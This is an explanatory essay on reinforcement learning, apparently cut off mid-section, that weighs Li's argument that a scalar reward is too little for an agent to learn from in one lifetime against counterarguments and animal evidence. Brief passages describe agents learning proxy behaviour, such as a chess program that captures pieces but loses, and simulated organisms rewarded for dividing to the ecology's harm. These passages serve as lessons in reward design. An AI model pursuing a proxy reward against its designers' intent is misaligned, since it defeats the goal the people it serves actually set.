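# Scalar Reward and Richer Reward Signals: Can a Goal Specification Carry What an Agent Needs to Learn in Its Lifetime?

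## What is a reward signal, and what is it for?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the system receives after it tries something. Nobody shows it the correct move, but over many tries it comes to favor whatever brought high rewards. Programs have learned to play backgammon and Go this way, and robots have learned to walk. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals learn from food and pain.

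Designers need a reward signal both to define success and to help the system learn how to achieve it. Researchers disagree about whether the system can learn well enough when the reward is a single number, especially if the system has only one lifetime to learn and cannot start over.

### The agent and its score

The learner is called an agent, meaning something that makes decisions, and everything it acts on is its environment. Li (2020), in *Some Insights into Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Systems*, uses the usual setup, in which at each time step the agent receives an observation, picks an action from a finite list and receives a reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions based on what it has observed. Li allows this rule to use the whole history of observations and to change from step to step, so the full sequence of rules determines everything the agent will ever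 do. Often the latest observation contains everything that matters for what comes next, and then it is simpler to speak of the agent's state.

The reward signal is the reward an agent receives at each step, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. The signal is nearly always a single number, which is called a scalar reward.

The agent tries to get a large return, which is its total reward over time, and taking a large reward at the next step may lower that total. Most systems discount rewards by multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 at the next step, 0.9 a step later, and 0.81 a step after that. An agent with γ at 0 considers only the next reward, while one with γ near 1 also gives substantial weight to rewards far in the future. Discounting also keeps the total finite when a run has no end.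 For example, a reward of 1 at every step of an endless run adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action in a particular state and following the policy afterwards. A value takes future rewards into account, so a state that brings no reward itself can still have a high value if rewarding states usually follow it. An agent with the correct Q-values for the best possible policy would not need to plan ahead, because it could simply take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

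### How Q-learning works

The agent does not have those numbers, so it has to estimate them. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is the classic method. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward that followed, and s′ the next state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry in the table for s′, which is the agent's current best guess about future reward from there. Adding the observed reward to this guess, discounted by γ, gives r + γ max Q(s′, a′), a new estimate of what the action was worth. Subtracting the old entry gives the error in the old estimate. The step size α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct. At 1 the new estimate replaces the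 old one, and at 0.1 the entry moves a tenth of the way toward it.

The guess about the future lets the method deal with delayed rewards. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026), which simulates organisms that live on a store of energy, divide and die, uses a simpler rule. Each entry moves a fifth of the way towards the latest reward, with no term for the next state. A learner using this rule can find out which action brings a reward now, but not that an unrewarded action leads to a state where another action is rewarded.

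Agents of this type usually take the action with the largest entry but sometimes pick one at random (one time in twenty in the ecology simulation). They need the random choices because the entry for an action they never try keeps its starting value. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the Q-learning table converges to the correct values with probability 1, whatever its starting values. This theorem doesn't limit how long convergence can take.

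### Evaluation and guidance

A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or for any move that doesn't end the game. This reward evaluates results well, because it ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, and the rules of chess distinguish no other outcomes. But it gives the program little guidance on how to play. In a forty-move game, the program receives only zeros until the game ends, then a single reward for the whole game. A −1 doesn't identify which move lost the game or which move would have saved it.

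In Q-learning, Q-values guide the agent, but it has to learn them from rewards before they are of any use. Li compares the reward to the pain of a fall and the Q-values to an inborn fear of heights.

Rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces as well as for winning is meant to give it more guidance, but the program may learn to capture pieces and still lose games. The standard advice is therefore to use the reward to specify what the designer wants, and to put knowledge of how to achieve it elsewhere, such as in the agent's starting policy or starting values.

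Much of the theoretical argument about reward concerns evaluation only. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which states that all we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, traces the hypothesis to 2004 and works out which requirements a goal must meet for it to be true. But one could fully accept the hypothesis and still doubt that an agent can learn anything quickly from the signal. Li takes roughly this position, leaving open whether a scalar reward can express every goal but arguing that it probably should not be the formulation for lifelong learning.

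### Where the number comes from

A programmer defines the reward, although textbook diagrams show it as an arrow from the environment to the agent. For example, a robot gets +1 for picking up an empty drinks can only because a programmer wrote a rule that assigns it.

Animals have no programmer, but the same point applies to them. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues redraw the diagram to split the environment into a part outside the animal and a part inside it, and they place the critic that computes the reward in the internal part. They borrow the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's distinction between rewards, which are objects or events that an animal comes back for, and reward signals, which certain neurons in its brain produce. The same bowl of food attracts an animal more when it is hungry than when it is full.

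The reward signal also does not have to track food or any other bodily need. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles with nothing to gain by solving them. Singh and colleagues conclude that animals evolved to find exploring rewarding. They think the evidence is against the alternative, that animals learn to associate exploring with being fed, partly because children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to form this association, and partly because the taste for exploring does not fade when no food follows. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) makes the more general point that natural environments contain no global reward, so an animal has to convert very different outcomes into an internal learning signal.

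The person or process that chooses a reward function can choose a bad one. The ecology simulation computes each organism's reward from the energy it has left after acting, including its child's energy if it divides. A successful division can therefore strengthen the habit of dividing even where repeated division harms the ecology as a whole. The standard by which a designer judges an agent (or by which evolution, loosely speaking, judges an animal) is different from the reward the agent learns from, although many systems use the same number for both.

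### One life or many

Most training in reinforcement learning is episodic, meaning that the world resets after each episode but the agent keeps what it has learned. When a board game ends, for example, the pieces go back to their starting squares, and the program plays again with everything it has learned still in its table.

Resets help the agent in several ways, as Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) describe in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*. The agent can sample the same starting conditions repeatedly, and the end of an episode is a cue to consolidate what it has learned. A reset can also refill a resource the agent used up, undo damage it did, or free it from a position it could not have escaped. Resets can also mislead the agent, because a stable world will look inconsistent if an exhausted resource silently reappears. Meinert and colleagues propose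 that continual learning should take place over one uninterrupted lifetime, in which the agent keeps learning and nothing restores an earlier state or erases the consequences of earlier actions. They also object to a less visible form of help. A designer who runs many complete lifetimes to find the best step size, and then reports the results for that step size, has given the agent information that a creature with one life could never have had.

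In the strict sense, a lifetime is one uninterrupted run of one agent, with no reset that undoes its mistakes. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) uses the word more loosely. A single lifetime there contains many episodes, so an agent that learns "within a lifetime" may have started over many times.

### A corridor with food at the end

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 0 and can step left or right, but a step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 4, where there is food, brings a reward of +1 and ends the run. Every other step brings 0, and γ is 0.9.

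The best policy is to go right four times. Its values follow from working backwards. From cell 3 the next step brings the food, so the value is 1. From cell 2 the food is one step further off, which gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Cell 1 gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and cell 0 gets 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The Q-values for a step left come from the same arithmetic, since such a step costs time but the agent can still turn round:

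| Cell | Best value | Q-value of right | Q-value of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

An agent that began life with this table would walk straight to the food, and Q-learning would not change the table. For example, the first step, from cell 0 to cell 1, gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.

An agent starts with every entry at 0. Its first step brings no reward, and the old entry and the largest entry for the next cell are both 0, so the error is 0 and nothing changes. The same is true of every later step until the one that enters cell 4. The agent's observations let it tell cell 2 from cell 1 all this time, but the update makes no use of them. Because all entries are tied, the agent moves at random and needs 20 steps on average to reach the food. If the food were in cell 40, the average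 would be 1,640.

When the agent reaches the food, with α at 0.5, the Q-value of going right from cell 3 rises from 0 to 0.5, and the rest of the table stays at zero. If the agent starts every later run at cell 0 and walks straight to the food, value spreads back one cell per run, and the Q-value of going right from cell 0 first rises above zero on the fourth run overall. If there is only one run, the agent learns only about cell 3, and it never returns there to use what it learned.

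### What an agent can bring with it

The long silence in the corridor depends partly on the zeros in the starting table. An agent that started with every entry at 1 would find its first step right disappointing (the error is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1), lower that entry, and try something else next time. It would be learning from the first step, though only that the food was not there. So what an agent can get out of a reward depends on what it has at birth, and there are several places to put that knowledge:

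- The prior, meaning what the agent assumes about the world before it has any experience. If it assumes that the cells lie in a row and that each step right moves it one cell along, then a single encounter with the food is enough for it to calculate the whole table.
- The starting policy, which here could simply be "go right".
- The starting Q-values. Each organism in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* carries an inherited table of 128 situations by three actions, and at birth it normally copies this into a second table, which its own experience then alters. The founders of the population start with zeros.
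- The learning rule. A rule that credits every step on the path to the food, instead of only the last one, would raise an entry in all four cells after one run.
- The reward function, if the designer pays the agent for getting nearer to the food as well as for reaching it.

Which of these the designer picks matters mainly when the agent's world differs from the corridor the designer had in mind. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, only a learned reward function passes from one lifetime to the next. The knowledge in it generalised to changes in the environment's dynamics and to a different kind of learning agent, while policies passed on in the same way generalised poorly. The corridor gives an idea of why. If the two controls are swapped, so that "right" moves the agent left, an agent with the fixed policy "go right" will push against the wall of cell 0 for the rest of its life.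 An agent rewarded for nearness to cell 4 has to relearn the controls, but its reward still favours the right end of the corridor.

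## Why might a single number be too little to learn from in one lifetime?

In the corridor, the agent reached the food once, learned something about cell 3, and had no further chance to use it. Li argues that an agent with a scalar reward is in that position throughout its life. It may gather useful experience, but only its successors benefit. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent lives for a fixed number of steps, T. Its objective is to maximise the expected sum of all the rewards it receives in that time, without discounting.
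2. The agent doesn't have that sum until it dies, when it is too late to learn anything.
3. Learning therefore happens between lives. An algorithm outside the agent collects its observations and its total reward, and gives a revised policy to the next agent. (Li calls successive agents generations, without meaning that the algorithm has to imitate evolution.)
4. Q-learning looks like a counterexample, because it corrects its table at every step. But when the objective is a sum over a fixed lifespan, the agent's observation has to include the time. No observation then occurs twice, so the agent never uses an entry that it has corrected.
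5. Its behaviour therefore depends on the Q-values it inherits. With random ones it behaves randomly all its life, and with correct ones it behaves perfectly from birth.
6. So the agent needs a second signal besides the reward. The reward specifies the goal, and the inherited Q-values hold what earlier generations found out about what the goal means for this type of agent.

Li concludes that an ordinary scalar reward carries too little information for an agent to learn from before it dies.

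### Waiting for the total

In Li's own setup, the agent receives a reward at every step. Halfway through its life, it doesn't yet know its total reward, but it doesn't need the total to decide what to do next. It can't change the rewards it has already received, so its choice should depend only on future rewards, and its earlier experience is evidence about those. For example, a shopkeeper who hopes to maximise her lifetime profit can notice in her first year that umbrellas sell when it rains, and stock more of them in her second.

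The premise holds for some reward functions. If a chess program's lifetime consisted of a single game, its only informative reward would come after its last move. A richer reward, such as a page of expert commentary, wouldn't help either if it came after the last move, because the program would never play again.

The argument depends on the claim that nothing early in life resembles anything later. Li relies on the clock to establish this.

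### Why the agent might need a clock

Suppose the corridor run continues after the agent reaches the food. The food grows back whenever the agent leaves cell 4, so each step from cell 3 into cell 4 brings another +1, and the agent lives for 1,000 steps. The best policy is to walk to the food and then move back and forth between cells 3 and 4, which brings a reward every second step. An agent in cell 3 can collect 500 more reward with 1,000 steps left, but only 5 with 10 steps left. No single entry for "cell 3, right" can equal both. For its Q-values to be correct for the undiscounted sum, the agent needs a separate entry for every time step.

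This turns a table of 10 entries (five cells and two actions) into one of 10,000. The agent visits 1,000 cell-and-time combinations, each exactly once. Suppose it goes right from cell 3 at step 20, finds the food, and raises the entry for that move at that step. If it is back in cell 3 at step 22, it looks up the entry for step 22, which is still zero. For a table of this kind, with one correction per step, Li is right that the agent might as well save all its corrections until the end of its life.

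Without the clock, the same agent would find the raised entry when it returned and go right again, having learned from one meal.

Some tasks require a clock. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a minimal example with two states, A and B. In A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of +1. It can never leave B, where every further step gives a reward of −1. The run ends after T steps, so the best plan is to wait in A and jump on the last step. An agent that has no clock and always does the same thing in A can do no better than stay there and collect nothing. In a simulated hopping task, an agent that could see the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain extra distance, because the fall would come too late to count.

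For tasks without a natural end, Pardo and colleagues recommend leaving the clock out. When a training run stops, the agent should count the estimated value of its last state, as though the run had continued. An agent trained this way in 200-step runs later hopped for at least a million steps. So whether an agent needs a clock depends on its objective, and the objective Li chose requires one.

### Learning with and without the clock

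Discounting almost entirely removes the need for a clock. In an endless life with γ at 0.9, going right from cell 3 is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, whatever the time. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) notes that endless discounted problems don't need policies that change with time, whereas problems with a fixed end do, except in trivial cases.

Even if the agent will die eventually, it can usually ignore this. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* that the value of a policy over the next h steps differs from its value over an endless future by at most γ^h R/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and R is the size of the largest possible reward. With γ at 0.9, R at 1 and 100 steps left to live, the difference is less than 0.0003.

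Li could reply that discounting changes the goal. An agent with γ at 0.9 prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 2 ten steps later, which it values at 0.70, although the later reward adds more to its lifetime total. This objection to discounting is fair, but it doesn't rule out scalar rewards, because an agent can maximise its average reward per step instead. In the corridor, an agent that shuttles averages 0.5 per step, whether early or late in its life. *You Only Live Once* (2022), which studies agents that must complete a task in a single attempt, points to a large literature on maximising average reward without resets.

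The agent can also keep the clock and learn anyway, if it uses each experience more than once. De Asis and colleagues store a separate table for each number of steps still to come. Table h holds the best expected reward over the next h steps, and the agent corrects it using table h − 1:

Q_h(s, a) ← Q_h(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q_{h−1}(s′, a′) − Q_h(s, a) ]

Table 0 contains only zeros, because an agent with no steps left can't collect anything. The reward r and the next state s′ don't depend on which table the agent is correcting, so it can correct all of them after every step. In the 1,000-step corridor, with no discounting and α at 0.5, the first meal raises the entry for going right from cell 3 to 0.5 in all 1,000 tables, including the one the agent will use when it returns to cell 3.

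De Asis and colleagues wanted to make learning more stable, not to address lifelong learning, but their method shows where Li's case goes wrong. Although the agent needs to know the current time step to choose an action, what it learns at step 20 may still apply to other steps. Harada's *Reinforcement Learning with Time* (1997) had already argued more generally that treating time as just another part of the state is inefficient because it ignores what is known about the structure of the environment.

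The method needs more computing resources as the number of tables grows, so an agent with a very long life would have to use a shorter horizon. It also assumes that the corridor works the same way at every step. Pardo and colleagues note that if the rewards or the effects of actions change with time, the agent can't apply one experience to many moments at once.

Li concedes in a footnote that the argument doesn't strictly hold for an agent that uses function approximation, which means computing Q-values from a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, instead of storing each one in a table. Adjusting the parameters to correct one Q-value also shifts others, including those for later times. Li calls this more a side effect than a desired property, which seems too dismissive. An agent that found food to the right of cell 3 at step 20 has good reason to expect food there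 at step 22, so it is useful for the lesson to carry over. The wrong lesson can carry over too, and De Asis and colleagues review cases in which learning with function approximation becomes unstable or diverges, but generalising badly is a very different problem from being unable to generalise.

### When the world itself never repeats

A stronger version of the argument would drop the clock and say that life really doesn't repeat itself. The mathematical guarantees for learning in a single run depend on repetition. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) bounds the number of steps that discounted Q-learning needs to estimate every Q-value to a chosen accuracy from one continuous run. Q-learning can therefore work within a single life, but the bound depends on how often the run visits its rarest combination of state and action, and on how long the run takes to settle into a steady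 pattern. There is no useful bound if one wrong step puts the agent in a pit for the rest of its life.

The number of steps can also be impractically large. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) notes that early theory let the number of samples go to infinity, which gives little guidance on how much data an agent needs. It also reports that standard forms of Q-learning need more data than necessary in some settings, while methods that first estimate how the environment works, then plan with that estimate, can reach the theoretical optimum. So Li's main example is a learner that uses its experience rather poorly, and its failures don't show that the reward is the problem.

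Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, share much of Li's dissatisfaction. They argue that the expected sum of rewards is a poor measure for an agent that must keep learning, because estimating an expectation requires either repeated runs from a similar starting point or a world in which the agent can undo its mistakes, and an agent in real life has neither. For example, a reader can never return to the state she was in before she read a sentence.

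But they keep the scalar reward and change how to judge the agent. Their agent sorts its possible histories into a finite number of states, so it can return to the same state even though the world never exactly repeats. For each situation the agent reached, they ask how much more reward it could have expected over the next H steps if it had changed its policy in some fixed way, such as by following one particular policy throughout. The average of these differences over the agent's life is its regret for not making that change. A good learner's regret should approach zero for every change on a chosen list, whether or not the environment repeats itself or lets the agent recover from its mistakes.

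Bowling and Elelimy accept that this measure can't straightforwardly rank two agents, because the agents' own actions will have led them into different situations. An agent could blunder into a bad situation and adapt to it very well. Still, the proposal shows that one can reject the lifetime sum, as Li does, without rejecting the single number.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

It helps to separate two claims in Li's argument:

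- **The strong claim** is that an agent can't learn within its lifetime from a scalar reward.
- **The weak claim** is that a scalar reward doesn't supply the knowledge an agent needs at the start of its life.

The strong claim is false in general. It holds for an agent that maximises an undiscounted sum over a fixed lifespan, keeps a separate table entry for every moment, and corrects only the entry for the moment it has just experienced. Changing any one of these conditions can let the corridor agent learn from its first meal. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well practical agents learn in a single lifetime.

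The weak claim still holds. An agent that starts with a table of zeros needs 1,640 steps on average to find food in cell 40, and no choice of discount factor will shorten the search. If the agent has only 1,000 steps to live, it is more likely than not to die before it finds the food.

However, the weak claim doesn't imply that the missing knowledge should come through the reward. The designer could put it elsewhere, for example in the starting policy, and some hints in the reward are equivalent to different starting Q-values. Adding more components to the reward doesn't necessarily help the agent learn, either. Ten numbers that are all zero until the agent reaches the food would give it no more guidance on how to get there than one such number.

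### How animals come to fear heights

Li's analogy for the two signals, the pain of a fall and an innate fear of heights, suggests that an animal must inherit whatever it doesn't learn from pain. Human infants don't fit this very well. In *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013) review evidence that babies who have just begun to crawl will go over the edge of a bed if nobody stops them, but avoid drops two to four weeks later.

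Experiments with a "visual cliff", a large table with a transparent top, show the same change. Tiles lie directly under the surface on one side and four feet below it on the other. Infants who have just started crawling head straight across the deep side when their mothers call them, but later they refuse.

Painful falls don't explain the change, because infants who have fallen more are not clearly more cautious. Nor does better eyesight, since infants can perceive depth two or three months before they are expected to show any wariness. Anderson and colleagues favour the explanation that crawling teaches infants to sense their own movement from the way the visible scene flows past them. Once they rely on that sense for balance, looking over a drop makes them feel unsteady. If this is right, infants acquire the fear within their own lives, from experience that is neither a reward nor a punishment.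 (A few infants do show wariness before they can crawl, so crawling can't be the only route.)

Mice fit the analogy more closely. In *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* (2024), Shang, Xie and colleagues put adult mice on a small open platform 30 cm above the ground. The mice had never been on one before. They crept to the edge, drew back and trembled, and their heart rates rose. In the dark, their behaviour didn't change with the height of the platform. Shang and colleagues call this fear innate and trace it to a particular brain pathway. But the mice were adults, so the experiment doesn't rule out that ordinary walking contributed to the fear, as crawling seems to in infants.

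The mice also learned. They were more fearful on their second visit to the platform than on their first, even when the visits were 30 days apart. Whatever they had inherited, one experience was enough to change their behavior later in the same lifetime, which Li's Q-learning agent can't do.

### Reward as a message

Li proposes extending the reward so that it can carry both signals. At each step the agent receives a message from a set the designer has chosen, and its learning algorithm turns the history of messages into a policy. A message could name a goal, divide it into smaller goals, or suggest a way of reaching it. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every message is a number. The designer has to plan the messages and the algorithm together, because a message is useless if the algorithm can't respond to it.

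Li describes this using formal language theory, treating a sequence of messages as a string of symbols. The aim is a language in which every valid string leads to an agent that learns successfully within its lifetime. This defines success but leaves open which messages would achieve it.

To make the idea concrete, Li builds a prototype around local goals, which are small tasks that the agent meets many times. A hungry person is mainly concerned with getting food, and not with the sum of her happiness until death. When she has eaten, another goal takes over, and hunger will come round again. Each message in the prototype has two parts. The reward state identifies the current local goal, and the reward value is a number that arrives only when that goal expires, because the agent has achieved it or run out of time. (The format comes from reward machines, an existing method of specifying rewards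 that depend on past events.)

The learning algorithm is evolutionary and keeps a pool of good policies for each reward state. When a local goal begins, the algorithm alters a policy from the pool, reruns one unchanged, or creates one at random. It follows that policy until it receives a reward value. If the pool is full, the new policy replaces the one with the lowest value, provided it did at least as well.

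The designer can add hints by giving a fairly high reward for reaching a place that is probably on the way to the goal. If the agent always received this reward, policies that reached that place and got no further could take over the pool. So the agent receives it only with a certain probability, and otherwise gets a low value. If a policy gets the low value when rerun, the algorithm puts it back at the bottom of the pool, where a better one can soon replace it.

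This design addresses the complaint that nothing recurs by giving the agent tasks that recur. The reward for each task is still a single number, and an agent with an ordinary scalar reward could benefit from the same recurrence.

### Fetching food through two tunnels

Li tested the prototype in a grid of 11 by 11 cells, of which the agent can occupy 74. The agent starts at home, fetches food from a source that never runs out, and carries it home before setting out again. Two tunnels connect home and food, and the left one makes the trip longer. The agent has a limit of 24 steps for each trip, which is enough if it knows the way. Its life lasts 100 million steps, and Li averaged the results over 20 runs.

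In the basic design, the agent gets +1 for completing a trip, −1 the first time it exceeds the limit, and 0 if it is still failing after that. A policy specifies one of four actions for each of the 74 cells, so for each trip there are 4⁷⁴ possible policies, or about 4 × 10⁴⁴. Very few of them work, so Li biased the algorithm towards generating policies that take the same action in similar positions, which makes the agent head somewhere instead of wandering. Li also added a hint to the reward value.

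One version of the hint rewarded distance. When the agent ran out of time, it had an 80% chance of receiving 0.01 for each cell of distance it had covered from its starting point, in any direction. Another version encouraged the agent to use the left tunnel, as if the designer knew only that longer route. An agent that had visited the left tunnel when time ran out received +0.6 with probability 0.8 and −0.2 otherwise. Completing a trip by that route earned +0.8 instead of +1, so the shorter route was still worth finding. The results below are for trips to the food.

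| Hint | Random policy generation | Biased policy generation |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered | Full success after about 25 million steps | Full success after about 8 million steps |
| Visiting the left tunnel | No full success within 100 million steps | Full success after 50 million steps, and the shorter route by 90 million |

The agent learns within one life and can eventually improve on a poor hint, but it learns very slowly. At 24 steps per attempt, 25 million steps contain more than a million attempts, and 8 million contain over 300,000. With the left-tunnel hint, the agent took nine-tenths of its life to find the better route. Li suggests that this hint worked more slowly because the agent received it only on reaching the tunnel, whereas almost any movement earned some reward for distance.

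The experiment can't show that richer rewards are better, because Li didn't compare them with an ordinary learner that uses a scalar reward. The obvious choice is Q-learning, which would need only 74 × 4 = 296 entries for each type of trip and could correct one at every step. The evolutionary algorithm scores a whole policy with one number at the end of an attempt, so it can't identify which of the agent's moves were good. Li also gives no learning curve for the basic design without hints, so we can't tell how much the hints helped. The improvement from 25 million steps to 8 million came from the bias in generating policies, which is not part of the reward.

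The agent received the hints as numbers, in the reward value. The only non-numeric part of the message was the reward state, which mainly showed the agent which trip it was on. The agent needed this because its observations included its position but not whether it was carrying food, so halfway along a tunnel it couldn't otherwise have known which way to go. If its observations had also included that fact, an agent with a scalar reward could have told the two trips apart too. It wouldn't have needed a clock either, since the shortest route is best however much of its life remains.

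## Can an agent rewarded with a single number still learn within its lifetime?

A year after Li's paper, Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) defended nearly the opposite view in *Reward is enough*. They propose that intelligence, along with abilities such as perception, language and social skill, serves the maximisation of a scalar reward.

Silver and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might have to recognise pebbles, find the right beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, and perhaps found a company. Nobody needs to reward these skills separately, because they all help the agent collect pebbles. Silver and colleagues take the goal as given and ask what abilities an agent would need to pursue it well, whereas the reward hypothesis is about whether a scalar can express every goal.

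### Innate and learned knowledge

Silver and colleagues define knowledge as information inside the agent, for example in the parameters it uses to choose actions or predict rewards. An agent may need some of this knowledge at birth. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions.

An agent can't be born knowing everything it might need. An early human could be born in the Arctic and need to know about polar bears and ice, or in Africa and need to know about lions and mud. She might later go blind, or live through a war or a plague of locusts. No brain has room for the details of every possible life, so she has to learn the details of her own. Silver and colleagues expect learned knowledge to matter more as environments become richer and lives longer.

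With the gazelle example, Silver and colleagues concede Li's weak claim that the reward doesn't supply the knowledge an agent needs at the start of its life. They say this knowledge comes from evolution in animals and from designers in machines. They also don't guarantee how much experience a learner will need, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. But they disagree with the strong claim, and conjecture that powerful agents in rich environments will become intelligent by trial and error.

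They also discuss whether the reward signal carries too little information to learn from. They answer that the agent can also learn from other things. It can learn to predict its observations and use the predictions to plan, or it can watch other agents. Its own value estimates help too, as they did in the corridor when value spread back from the food. This is a good answer to Li, but it makes the title a little misleading, because the reward is supposed to be enough as a goal, while much of the information comes from elsewhere.

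Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. AlphaZero played a huge number of games, each starting from an empty board. Its success is strong evidence that an agent can learn from a sparse scalar reward, but not that it can do so in a single life without resets.

### The objection that some knowledge must come first

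In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argues that reward maximisation can't account for knowledge. Silver and colleagues had imagined a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness that would have to learn about utensils, remember where they go, and encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the robot can't learn by trial and error that it mustn't kill anyone, and that nobody would let it break crockery until it learned not to. It must know these things beforehand, so the knowledge has to come from outside its task.

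Silver and colleagues could agree with most of this, since the robot is in the same position as the gazelle. The dispute is partly about how to classify what the designer builds in. Silver and colleagues count it as part of a good reward-maximising agent, whereas Glukhov counts it as evidence that the agent relies on something besides reward.

Glukhov also objects that information inside an agent can be false or irrelevant, so it shouldn't automatically count as knowledge. That is fair, but reward could still correct the false beliefs that matter.

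A more serious objection concerns the balance between innate and learned knowledge. Learning takes time and computing power, and in a fast-changing environment the agent may learn something too late to use it. Glukhov argues that an agent generally can't work out how much learning is worthwhile, so someone outside the agent has to decide.

There is a precise way to work it out, however, if the agent has a prior.

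### Treating beliefs as part of the state

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, describe the Bayes-adaptive decision problem, an idea that goes back to 1959. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, but it starts with a prior that gives each possible world a probability. After each step it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule:

p(M | h) ∝ p(h | M) p(M)

Here M is a possible world and h is the agent's history (all the states, actions and rewards so far). Under this rule, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each world by the probability that this world would have produced that history, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

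The history also becomes part of the state. Two agents in the same place with different histories are in different states, because they have different beliefs and therefore expect different rewards. An action can then be valuable because it brings a reward now, or because it leads to a state in which the agent knows more and can collect more reward later. An agent that maximises its ordinary expected return will explore exactly as much as its prior justifies, so it doesn't need an extra reward for curiosity.

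For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. The safe arm pays 0.6 on every pull. The agent has never tried the other arm, which either pays 1 every time or never pays. The agent thinks there is a 0.3 probability that this arm pays.

If the agent had only one pull left, it should choose the safe arm, since its expected reward is 0.6 and the unknown arm's is 0.3. Trying the unknown arm therefore gives up 0.3 on average. But after one trial, the agent knows which arm is better for every later pull. If it is the unknown arm, the agent gains an extra 0.4 on each of those pulls. This has a probability of 0.3, so the trial adds an average of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 per later pull. Two later pulls add 0.24, which is less than the 0.3 given up, but three add 0.36. So the trial is worthwhile if the agent has at least four pulls in its lifetime.

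Over a life of n pulls, an agent that never tries the unknown arm collects 0.6n. An agent that tries it first, and returns to the safe arm if it gets nothing, can expect

0.3n + 0.7 × 0.6(n − 1) = 0.72n − 0.42.

For 100 pulls, that is 71.58 against 60.

Now suppose the agent thinks the unknown arm has only a 0.001 probability of giving a reward. Trying it reduces reward by 0.599 on average and adds just 0.0004 for each later pull, so the trial is worthwhile only if the agent lives for at least about 1,500 pulls.

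| Pulls in the agent's life | Never try the unknown arm | Try it first, prior 0.3 | Try it first, prior 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.74 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.46 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 60 | 71.58 | 59.44 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 7,199.58 | 6,003.40 |

The reward function is the same for both priors. Suppose the unknown arm does give reward and each agent has 100 pulls in its lifetime. The agent with the 0.3 prior discovers the reward at once and collects 100. The agent with the 0.001 prior collects 60 and never learns that the unknown arm is better. More detailed feedback about the safe arm wouldn't help it, because that feedback contains no information about the unknown arm.

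This partly answers Glukhov's third objection. Given a prior and the length of its life, an agent can calculate whether to use a pull for learning. It can't calculate the prior this way, so the prior has to come from somewhere else.

Ordinary Q-learning doesn't make this calculation. Once the safe arm has given a reward, an agent that makes one choice in twenty at random tries the unknown arm about once in 40 pulls. It keeps trying the unknown arm at that rate even if the arm gives no reward. Lidayan and colleagues note that commonly used algorithms don't inherently account for the value of information.

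An agent that explores optimally may still not find the best policy. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a guaranteed reward of 21, or take a penalty of 5 to crawl to a bush, which has a 10% chance of being a better source of food. If the caterpillar discounts the future heavily, it should stay on the weed, even though the bush may be better.

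The Bayes-adaptive problem also exposes a gap in Li's argument that an agent can't learn if no observation recurs. No state recurs there, because the history gets longer at every step. Yet an agent can still learn by following the policy "try the unknown arm once, then keep whichever arm is better". It never has to correct this policy, because the policy already specifies how to respond to each reward. Li's definition lets a policy depend on the whole history, so an agent in Li's framework could inherit a policy that lets it learn.

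### Training an agent to learn

The two-arm problem is easy to solve by hand, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of pulls. With two arms and two possible results per pull, a life of ten pulls has 4¹⁰ possible histories, or about a million.

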